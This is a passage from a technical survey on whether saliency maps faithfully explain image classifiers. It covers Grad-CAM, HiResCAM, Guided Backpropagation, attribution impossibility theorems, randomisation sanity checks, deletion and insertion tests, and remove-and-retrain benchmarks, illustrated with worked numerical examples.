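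They also reject users' success at a task as evidence of faithfulness, even though a map that helps people would seem to contain some truth about the model. Their counterexample is an invented heatmap for a text classifier that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they accept more of the correct outputs and fewer of the wrong ones, although the highlights have nothing to do with the classifier's reasoning. The equivalent for the ranger would be a program that marks the animal beside every correct label and a patch of sky beside every wrong one. The ranger's trust would be well calibrated, but they would never find out about the snow.

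The unfaithful map helped the ranger decide which labels to accept, so someone who cares only about usefulness could use this example to defend it. But the program can choose whether to highlight the animal or the sky only if it has some signal of which labels are wrong. Given that signal, a plain warning beside the label would serve the ranger just as well, without a false picture. The map would also hinder a developer trying to repair the classifier, because it would lead them to study the sky.

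Because Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, they object when researchers declare a method unfaithful based on a single constructed case in which it fails. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, and they left developing a way to measure this as a challenge to the field. They want to be able to call a method "sufficiently faithful" for practical use. How much faithfulness is sufficient depends on the use, so their goal also involves usefulness.

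### The case for usefulness

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations when they want something from a system that they have not managed to specify fully. Machines can sort letters by postal code without explanations because mistakes do little harm, or because long experience has shown that the system works. But nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might be unsafe, for example, or every form of unfairness to guard against. An explanation is then a means of checking for safety or fairness, and it is good if it improves the checking.

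Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore favour application-grounded evaluation, in which real experts do their real task. If a map is supposed to help doctors catch a model's errors, the experiment should count the errors they catch with it and compare that with how many they catch with explanations written by people. Simpler experiments with lay people are cheaper and can test more general properties. Scores that involve no people are proxies, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of explanation. By this standard, a high correlation with occlusion maps is not a reason to use a method until such validation exists. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) later found in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that common faithfulness scores did not predict which maps helped people, which supports the demand for validation.

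However, the argument from incomplete lists is also a reason not to rely on task performance alone. Researchers must know which faults a model has to score an experiment, but explanations are needed for the faults that nobody has listed. Maps that helped doctors find ten planted faults might be useless for finding an eleventh, unless they helped because they reflected what the model was doing. Faithfulness is therefore a reason to expect success on one task to carry over to another. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat this carry-over as an open problem. They propose recording how well each method works on each real task and looking for hidden factors that explain the pattern, but each entry would require an experiment in a real application.

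### Is there a trade-off?

Selvaraju and colleagues argue that a more faithful visualisation is typically harder to interpret. They suggest that a fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model, which nobody could read. Colin and colleagues describe the same extreme, as a list of all the classifier's parameters. At the opposite extreme, they describe an explanation so simplified that people understand it easily but are misled by it. They place the most useful explanation somewhere between the two.

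This argument shows that a complete explanation would be unreadable, but not that a readable map has to be unfaithful or that a faithful one has to look odd. An explanation can leave out a lot and still be accurate. "The snow raised the wolf score more than the animal did" omits nearly everything about the snow classifier, but it is true. A map can also be detailed and wrong everywhere. Simplicity is different from plausibility too, since one bright patch on the snow is as simple as one on the muzzle, but only the patch on the muzzle looks reasonable. If a classifier does rely on the animal, a single map can be simple, plausible and faithful.

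Part of the trade-off remains because a simple map can leave out how parts of the input interact. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heatmaps rest on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently. Suppose a classifier outputs "wolf" only if it finds both snow and trees. Hiding either one removes the whole score, but a map with one number per region cannot show that both are required. A second map or a sentence of text could show this, but it would make the explanation more complicated. How much accuracy a simple map loses therefore depends on the model.

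Even where a trade-off exists, current methods may be far from the point where improving on one goal means doing worse on the other. Guided Grad-CAM, for example, did better than Guided Backpropagation on both faithfulness and class discrimination. The claim that the best explanation lies between the two extremes is also hard to test, since it fits any result in which neither extreme is best.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different conflict. When two features go together in the data, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose every wolf photograph has both snow and a grey sky. One classifier could rely on the snow and another, equally accurate, on the sky. A ranking that is faithful to each classifier has to change when one replaces the other, so a stable ranking is wrong about one of them unless it is incomplete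 and leaves the two cues unranked. A ranger who saw the highlight move from the snow to the sky after routine retraining might well conclude that the maps were unreliable, even though both were accurate.

### How Grad-CAM can mark places the model ignored

Two methods that produce equally simple maps can differ in faithfulness. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace a fault in Grad-CAM to its averaging step, which HiResCAM leaves out:

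$$H^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. Take a network with a single feature map, with these activations and gradients:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The average gradient is 1/4. Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by this average, while HiResCAM uses the four gradients as they are:

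$$L_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM gives both corners the same brightness. If the network ends in one fully connected layer, the gradients are that layer's weights, and the class score is 1 × 4 + 0 × 4 = 4, plus a constant, so the bottom-right activation contributes nothing. If that activation rose to 400, the score would stay the same, but Grad-CAM would make the bottom-right corner a hundred times brighter than the corner that contributes to the score.

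The same reasoning gives HiResCAM its guarantee. In a network that ends in one fully connected layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the last convolutional layer, plus a constant. HiResCAM at this layer shows the terms of the sum at their locations. The cells of the map therefore add up to the score minus the constant, before software removes the negative values. Draelos and Carin prove the guarantee only for such networks and only at this layer, so it does not cover VGG-16, which ends in three fully connected layers.

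Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps at the last convolutional layer of many common networks. This is because standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, like the networks rebuilt for class activation maps, average each feature map before a single final layer. To compare the two methods, Draelos and Carin had to use variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step. They report that HiResCAM's distance from the locations the model used was zero for every class, but they took those locations from the HiResCAM map itself, so the result adds no evidence beyond the proof.

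Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, ran an independent check using a network similar to VGG-16. They permanently set to zero the weights that connected the lower nine of the last layer's 14 rows to the rest of the network. Because each cell in that layer draws on a wide patch of the image, only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, the "blind strip", could not affect the output at all. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% without the blind strip. The test used 100 composite pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind strip. A score of 0 meant the map showed nothing in the strip, and a map of uniform brightness would have scored 49. Grad-CAM scored 22.7 on average and HiResCAM scored 0.0.

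HiResCAM was wrong in a different way in this test. Its maps were blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only 24% was invisible to the network. The guarantee applies to cells of the last layer, and those cells respond to pixels well outside the squares they cover on the stretched map. A blank area on a HiResCAM map therefore does not prove that the network did not use that part of the image.

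Draelos and Carin also showed 42 crowd workers the two kinds of map side by side, without saying which was which, for 250 image-class pairs from PASCAL VOC 2012. The workers gave 3,750 answers about which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. For 18 of the 20 classes, they more often chose Grad-CAM as the more focused. For sofas the split was 80% to 13%, with the rest seeing no difference. Grad-CAM's maps were therefore more plausible, although the method is less faithful. The study did not measure trust or usefulness, because workers did not rate the model or use the maps for a task.

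Users can also prefer the more faithful map. Draelos and Carin found that for some lung abnormalities in chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor shown only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected a model that was using the correct region.

### Guided Backpropagation as a partial copy of the image

Guided Backpropagation produces sharp maps that barely change from one class to another. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain both facts by showing that the method partly reconstructs its input. They begin with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer, one fully connected layer and random weights. They prove that, with enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map for any class is approximately the input image.

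The proof considers one small patch of the image at a time. For a patch $y$, the map is proportional to

$$\sum_{i \,:\, w_i \cdot y > 0} \max(v_i, 0)\, w_i$$

where $w_i$ is a filter and $v_i$ is the weight that connects its output at that patch to the class score. The sum includes only filters that respond to the patch, and these point roughly the same way as the patch does. Take a patch of two pixels, (1, 1), and four filters: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Only the first two respond, and they add up to (1, 1), a copy of the patch. The ordinary gradient multiplies each filter by $v_i$, which is as likely to be negative as positive, so the terms tend to cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative weights. The filters then reinforce each other, and with enough of them the differences between the positive weights average out. By Nie and colleagues' estimate,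 about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough for a close copy.

For a random network, a noisy saliency map is accurate, and a clear picture of a cat is misleading even though it is more plausible.

Training changes the result but does not remove the problem. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so the map recovers only the parts of the image that contain those patterns. Nie and colleagues argue that this filtering is nearly the same for every class, because the weights into different neurons of VGG-16's first fully connected layer have similar distributions. This step is an approximation that they illustrate with two randomly chosen neurons but do not prove. Their experiments support the conclusion more strongly. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, switching to another class changed the Guided Backpropagation map far less than the gradient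 map. When they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby" (a tall fur hat), the gradient map changed markedly, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

Nie and colleagues describe the maps as in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. This is slightly too strong for a trained network, since the maps depend on which patterns the convolutional layers let through, and they may be useful for studying those layers. But a user who wants to know why the network chose one label over another learns almost nothing from them, however good they look.

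### What some attributions cannot reveal

Choosing a method for its mathematical properties, as the faults in Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation might suggest, does not always give users the information they want. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that two popular properties, completeness and linearity, do not make a method's scores informative about how the output changes if a feature changes a little, which users often want to know. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for the baseline. (Completeness here has nothing to do with how much of the model an explanation describes.) A method is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score that its own function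 would get alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which divides the output among features with a rule from game theory.

To show the problem with a single pixel, suppose its brightness is 0.8 and the baseline is black (0). The table gives the class scores of three models at several brightness levels, and the scores change linearly between those levels.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.9 | Attribution | Effect of brightening the pixel |
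|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | Score rises |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | Score falls |
| C | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | Score rises |

With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0. Models A and B have the same attribution but respond to brightening in opposite ways. Models A and C behave identically near 0.8, but one has an attribution of 1 and the other 0. A user therefore cannot infer from a high attribution that brightening the pixel raises the score, or from a zero attribution that the pixel has no effect.

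The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and must decide which of two behaviours the model has near the input. Sensitivity is the user's worst-case probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present. Specificity is the worst-case probability of not reporting it when the model has the first behaviour. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its output,

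$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the user is asking about, as a black baseline usually does. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as in the table. Neural networks of moderate size can do this. If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem does not apply, and most attribution methods give the right answer.

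An obvious objection is that training may never produce the awkward models that the proof constructs. Bilodeau and colleagues answer it in two ways. They analyse a very simple family of models, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, and prove that under their conditions the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the true slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained convolutional networks on three standard image collections and tested whether attributions revealed how the output responded to changes in single pixels. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing. But so were gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, so something besides completeness and linearity must have been at work. Single pixels are also a harsh test, because people look at regions of a map. (The theorem itself extends to groups of features.)

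Despite this result, the Integrated Gradients attribution of 1 for model B is correct, because the score is 1 higher than it would be for a black pixel. The mistake is to read the attribution as the effect of a small change. Plain gradients do measure that effect, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they always succeed if the change is small enough. In the table, the slope at 0.8 is 1 for models A and C and −1 for model B. For larger changes, gradients can fail too, as with the saturated input, where the gradient is zero.

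The theorem also does not cover Grad-CAM, since its rescaled values do not add up to a difference in output. Designers of newer methods have deliberately avoided the theorem's conditions. *Prospector Heads* (2024) gives the theorem as a main reason for avoiding completeness and linearity, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, comes with a proof that it has neither property. Falling outside the theorem only means that one argument against a method does not apply. The method can still be unfaithful, as Grad-CAM is when it highlights the ignored corner.

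Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think the properties usually required of attribution methods are the wrong place to start. They consider methods that are complete and linear and give zero to any feature that never affects the output. If the model is nearly linear, all such methods must give almost the same result, the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline. Their bound on the difference grows with the number of features, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, so the bound may be too loose to matter for images. In their own approach, they keep only linearity and build attributions from very simple functions whose explanation seems obvious. Even for these functions, several choices seem reasonable and lead to different methods, so the mathematics does not determine a single correct map.

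Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question before the method, which is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's position. The difference is that their questions have answers in the model, so nobody needs an experiment with people to check them. To find out whether a model responds to a watermark, for instance, a user can change the watermark's pixels at random many times and watch the output. If the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in one pixel, then $n$ trials detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$ with probability at least

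$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials give 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of pixels that change together, and for ten pixels Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 trials for a detection rate above 90%. That is affordable for a user who already suspects a particular mark on an X-ray, but it is no way to search a whole photograph for a cue that nobody has thought of.

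## Tests of faithfulness that need no human judges

The proofs about attribution methods cover only certain networks, such as those that end in a single fully connected layer. For other networks, researchers have to measure faithfulness without knowing what a correct map would look like, so they change something that ought to matter and observe the effect. Randomisation tests damage the model and compare the maps before and after. Removal tests take pixels out of the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and track the model's output.

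### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two randomisation tests. The first compares an image's map from a trained network with its map from a network of the same design with random weights. If the two maps are nearly the same, the method cannot be showing anything the network learned. In the main version, they randomised the trained network's weights block by block, from the class scores down to the first layer, and computed a new map after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet.

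In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network can only have memorised which label goes with which image, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the method does not show what connects images to their labels. They ran this test on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

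They compared maps using the rank correlation of the pixels' scores, once with the signs kept and once with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch, and a measure based on the directions of edges.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear on Inception v3, where its maps stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of the two failing methods. With shuffled labels, Grad-CAM's highlights became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation's maps also changed visibly, but they still gave positive scores to most of each digit.

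Integrated Gradients produced a mixed result. After several blocks of Inception v3 had become random, the outline of a bird was still easy to see in its maps, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The cause is the multiplication by each pixel's distance from the baseline. Suppose the baseline is black and four pixels run from the dark background into a bright digit:

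| Pixel brightness | Average gradient, trained | Attribution, trained | Average gradient, scrambled | Attribution, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | −2 | −1.8 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | 1 | 0.8 |

The gradients have nothing in common, but both maps are blank on the background and strong on the digit. When Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues left out the multiplication by the input in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), the SSIM between the original and scrambled maps fell to about half, and the maps looked random from the third scrambled layer onwards.

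A pixel that matches the baseline should get zero attribution whatever the network, so the surviving outline is not exactly an error. The information about the network is in the signs of the attributions, but software often discards these when it draws the map. A user who sees only the outline therefore cannot tell a trained network from one with randomized weights.

### The comparison with an edge detector

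An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no model or training data, so it cannot explain a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for the same photographs and found them strikingly similar. Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps closest to the edge detector's, and they also reacted least to randomisation. A person who sees a bird's outline highlighted beside the label "bird" may easily take the outline for the reason the model chose that label.

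A network with one convolutional layer shows how such edges can arise. If it has a single 3 by 3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter positions are active. Inside a uniform area, the same positions are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active positions changes and the gradient changes with it, so the edge appears on the map whatever the filter's weights are. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they do not prove it.

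### How Guided Grad-CAM can win with people and fail here

Guided Grad-CAM had the best results in the original studies of class discrimination and trust. It failed under randomisation, but this does not contradict those results, because the experiments varied different things.

In the class study, every map came from a trained network, and workers could recognise a horse by its outline whether or not training had affected that outline. The trust study compared networks with different architectures, whereas the randomisation test keeps the architecture fixed and changes only the weights. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a map that does not depend on the weights may still reflect the architecture, so the workers' preference may not have depended on what either network had learned.

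Guided Grad-CAM fails even though Grad-CAM, one of the two methods it combines, passes. This is probably partly because most ImageNet pictures show one object near the middle. If a scrambled network's Grad-CAM map still covers much of that object, the same Guided Backpropagation outlines stay visible.

The randomisation result matters more for calibrated trust than the workers' preference does, because maps that do not depend on a network's weights cannot show users that retraining has damaged it.

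### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the results came from the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network that represents the picture reasonably well and a trained network that relies on the digit will give similar maps of the digit, and both maps will be correct.

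They therefore built tasks in which the right map for a trained network differs from the map for a random one. In the first, they erased the bottom half of the digit in half of the pictures and trained a network to identify the incomplete ones. In another, they placed two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed both tasks. In the espresso and baboon example, its map marked only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for a random one.

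This seems to conflict with the analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that Guided Backpropagation's maps are almost the same for every class. The two findings are compatible if training on the paired pictures made the convolutional layers stop responding to baboons, since the method shows which patterns those layers respond to. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has to recognise both baboons and espressos, so its layers respond to both. Yona and Greenfeld judged their maps by eye, and their result does not show that Guided Backpropagation can reveal why such a classifier chose one class over another. They conclude that the randomisation test may be too easy to pass to help much in choosing between methods.

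Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further problems. The first is that noise does very well. One of the factors in SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated patterns of specks have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as completely different. A program that printed fresh random specks for every network would get nearly the best possible score. Gradient maps are noisy, so some of their success may come from the noise.

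The second problem is that a network with scrambled upper layers is still partly the original network. If the intact lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the scrambling. In ResNet-34, connections that skip layers carry so much of the signal that the 1,000 class scores remained correlated with their old values after one layer was randomised. A faithful map should then stay partly the same, but the test penalises maps that do.

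Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation clearly beat gradients and Integrated Gradients in a test that replaced regions of the image with a blurred copy. A method can fail one kind of test and do well on another because they measure different things. The regions that a classifier needs may coincide with strong edges, so a method that finds edges can highlight those regions without using the classifier's weights.

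The result of the weight test also depends on the model's design. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the test on three networks that draw boxes around objects. Guided Backpropagation passed easily on EfficientDet-D0. The method discards negative gradients at ReLUs, and this network has no ReLUs, so the method behaves like the plain gradient. On the older Faster R-CNN, its maps turned into checkerboard patterns, which kept the SSIM high although they no longer showed the object. Padmanabhan and colleagues used only 15 images and scored the maps partly by eye, but the ReLU result follows from how the method works.

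Researchers still use the weight test, some more strictly than others. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method whose maps resemble an edge detector's, and uses the test to show that the resemblance is superficial. Across 100 ImageNet images, the correlation between maps from trained and fully random networks was 0.278, and the highlighted regions overlapped by only 4%. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 for one of its own methods after randomising the last three layers of VGG-16. Citing Binder and colleagues, it treats the test as a complementary diagnostic and does not reject the method. Their objections explain some similarity after randomisation, but a correlation of 1.00 means that the trained weights of those three layers had almost no effect on how the method ranked pixels.

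### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion avoid scrambled networks and keep the original model throughout. For deletion, software hides the pixels that the map ranks highest, then the next highest, and so on until the whole image is gone, recording the probability of the class at each step. A faithful map should make the probability fall quickly. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a faithful map should make the probability rise quickly. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the deletion score as

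$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} f_c\left(x_{\mathrm{del}}^{(k)}\right)$$

where $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and $x_{\mathrm{del}}^{(k)}$ is the image without its $k$ highest-ranked pixels. The insertion score is the same average over the partly restored images. Each average is the area under a curve whose horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the snow classifier gives a 0.9 probability of "wolf" to a photograph with four patches: snow, animal, trees and sky. One map ranks the snow first and the animal second, and another reverses those two. Both rank the trees third and the sky last.

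| Patches hidden or restored | Deletion, snow first | Deletion, animal first | Insertion, snow first | Insertion, animal first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Area | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The map that ranks the snow first does better on both tests, with a lower deletion score and a higher insertion score. Unlike the pointing game, these scores do not favor a map that marks the animal when the classifier relies on the snow. They depend only on the order of the patches, so a map that gave the snow 51% of the credit would score the same as one that gave it 99%.

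*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists three choices that affect such tests: the size of the pieces removed, what replaces them, and whether the curve shows the probability of the predicted class or the correct one. The last choice matters when the model is wrong. If a classifier labels a husky "wolf" because of the snow around it, a faithful map for "wolf" marks the snow. Hiding the snow lowers the probability of "wolf" and raises that of "husky". A researcher who tracked the correct class would see the curve rise and wrongly conclude that the map was unfaithful.

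Insertion and deletion scores can also rank methods differently, as *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found for networks that label every pixel of an image. In that study, insertion tended to favour broader maps.

### What replaces a removed pixel

A network can't process an image with missing pixels, so a test that removes pixels has to replace them with something. The usual replacements are black or grey pixels, noise, and a blurred copy of the image. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a standard version in which deletion replaces pixels with zeros and insertion starts from a blurred copy, so the two halves of one evaluation use different replacements.

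Every fill creates images unlike those the network was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the original network failed largely because the damaged photographs differed from its training images. A deletion curve can therefore fall sharply even if the hidden pixels were unimportant.

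The fill can also determine which method scores better. For example, a model with two input pixels and the score $5x_1 + x_2$ gives 1.4 when $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.9$. The gradient ranks the first pixel higher, because 5 is more than 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 0.5 and 0.9, which ranks the second pixel higher.

| Fill | Deletion score, gradient's order | Deletion score, gradient × input's order | Better order |
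|---|---|---|---|
| Set the pixel to black | (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45 | (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25 | Gradient × input |
| Darken the pixel by 0.1 | (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 | (1.3 + 0.8)/2 = 1.05 | Gradient |

The model and the maps are the same in both rows. Setting a pixel to black removes its whole contribution, which depends on its brightness, whereas the effect of darkening every pixel by the same amount depends only on the weight. Each fill therefore implies a different definition of importance and favours the method that uses the same definition.

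Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models, filling deleted pixels with black favours gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages random masks. They also claim that adding random noise instead favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad, but their proof of the second claim has a sign error. Noise that brightens a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, so the best deletion order is then the reverse of the gradient's. They are still right that the best order changes with the fill.

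Picard and colleagues found the same thing in a real network, ResNet-50. They ranked over 15 attribution methods by deletion on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking changed greatly from one fill to another, so a researcher could choose a fill that makes a favoured method win. The ranking by insertion was much steadier across 11 fills, but this was because, on average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unfamiliar to the network, judged by how far its internal activations were from those for any training image. Insertion therefore mostly rewards maps that quickly turn a strange image into a normal one. Most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images, so they think deletion could be reliable with a good enough fill.

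Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also made the images stranger. Filling the gap with a realistic guess from an image generator fails when a faithful map is most useful. If a model classifies a photograph of a husky by the snow, the generator replaces the snow with more snow, so the score stays high and the correct map looks wrong. Picard and colleagues instead compute a "blank" image for each network by searching for a picture that brings the activations in its second-to-last layer to zero. For the same degree of strangeness, this blank removed more information than the other fills. However, each network needs its own blank, and the search isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

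Some researchers now build methods to do well on these scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the areas under the two curves directly, and Schinagl and colleagues train a second network to produce maps that score well on them. Such maps identify pixels whose removal changes the classifier's output. But a network trained this way can also learn patterns of damage that change the output without covering any real evidence, and Schinagl and colleagues had to take steps against such artefacts. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness when the method was trained on that score.

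### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which deals with unfamiliar images by retraining the network. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. If its accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels carried information that the rest of the image lacked. They tested 18 methods at several levels of removal on three image datasets, training five networks for each combination.

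A check on artificial data shows the advantage of retraining. Only 4 of the 16 features carried information, and a deliberately wrong ranking put those 4 last. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the wrong ranking looked good. Accuracy with retraining held until three quarters of the features were gone.

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better on photographs than an edge detector or removing pixels at random. Neither did SmoothGrad, although people like its cleaner maps. Two SmoothGrad variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

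ROAR scores a retrained network rather than the one the maps explain, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. In the wolf example, if a map marked the snow, removing it and retraining would produce a network that relies on the ears and muzzle, and accuracy would stay high. If the map marked the animal instead, the retrained network would rely on the snow. ROAR would give both maps a bad score, even though one of them describes the original classifier correctly. Hooker and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy at higher levels of removal, when the last redundant cue disappears. Such a drop would reveal the redundancy, but not which cue the original network used.

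Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a second weakness in ROAR. Blurring a saliency map before running the test improved its score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring uses neither the model nor the photograph and so cannot add information about the model. Blurring also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant of ROAR.

The shape of the removed area explains much of this. On a collection of bird photographs, removing 90% of the pixels at random left a retrained network with 62% accuracy, because the remaining pixels still showed the bird's rough outline. Removing one random rectangle of the same total size left the network with 5% accuracy. Neither removal used any information about the model. Song and colleagues' result also casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the winners in Hooker and colleagues'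 experiment. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Part of the winners' lead may come from the shape of the areas they removed.

### Rankings in a 2026 benchmark

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compared 15 methods on nine measures, using three image collections and two kinds of classifier. It focused mainly on computationally demanding variants of Integrated Gradients. These use an image generator to choose the baseline and to replace the straight path from baseline to image with a curved one, meant to avoid unnatural images along the way.

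Kavak and Wachinger tested the changes separately. Straightening the curved paths made no consistent difference with one generator and improved most results with the other. Giving each image a baseline that the generator had made for a different image improved the deletion score in all 12 settings. Replacing the generator with a baseline of random noise worked as well or better. The black baseline had caused the problem, and noise fixed it with almost no extra computation. Averaging over 16 noise baselines, a method they call Expected Gaussian IG, ranked first on seven of the nine measures.

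The table gives averages for some of the methods. Faithfulness correlation measures whether random groups of pixels with higher total scores cause larger drops in the output. Class similarity compares the map for the correct class with the map for another random class, and a value of 1 means they are identical.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) | Class similarity (lower is better) |
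|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.000 | 0.837 | 0.980 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.218 | 0.214 | −0.002 | 0.909 | 0.860 |
| Gradient (absolute values) | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.006 | 0.670 | 0.562 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
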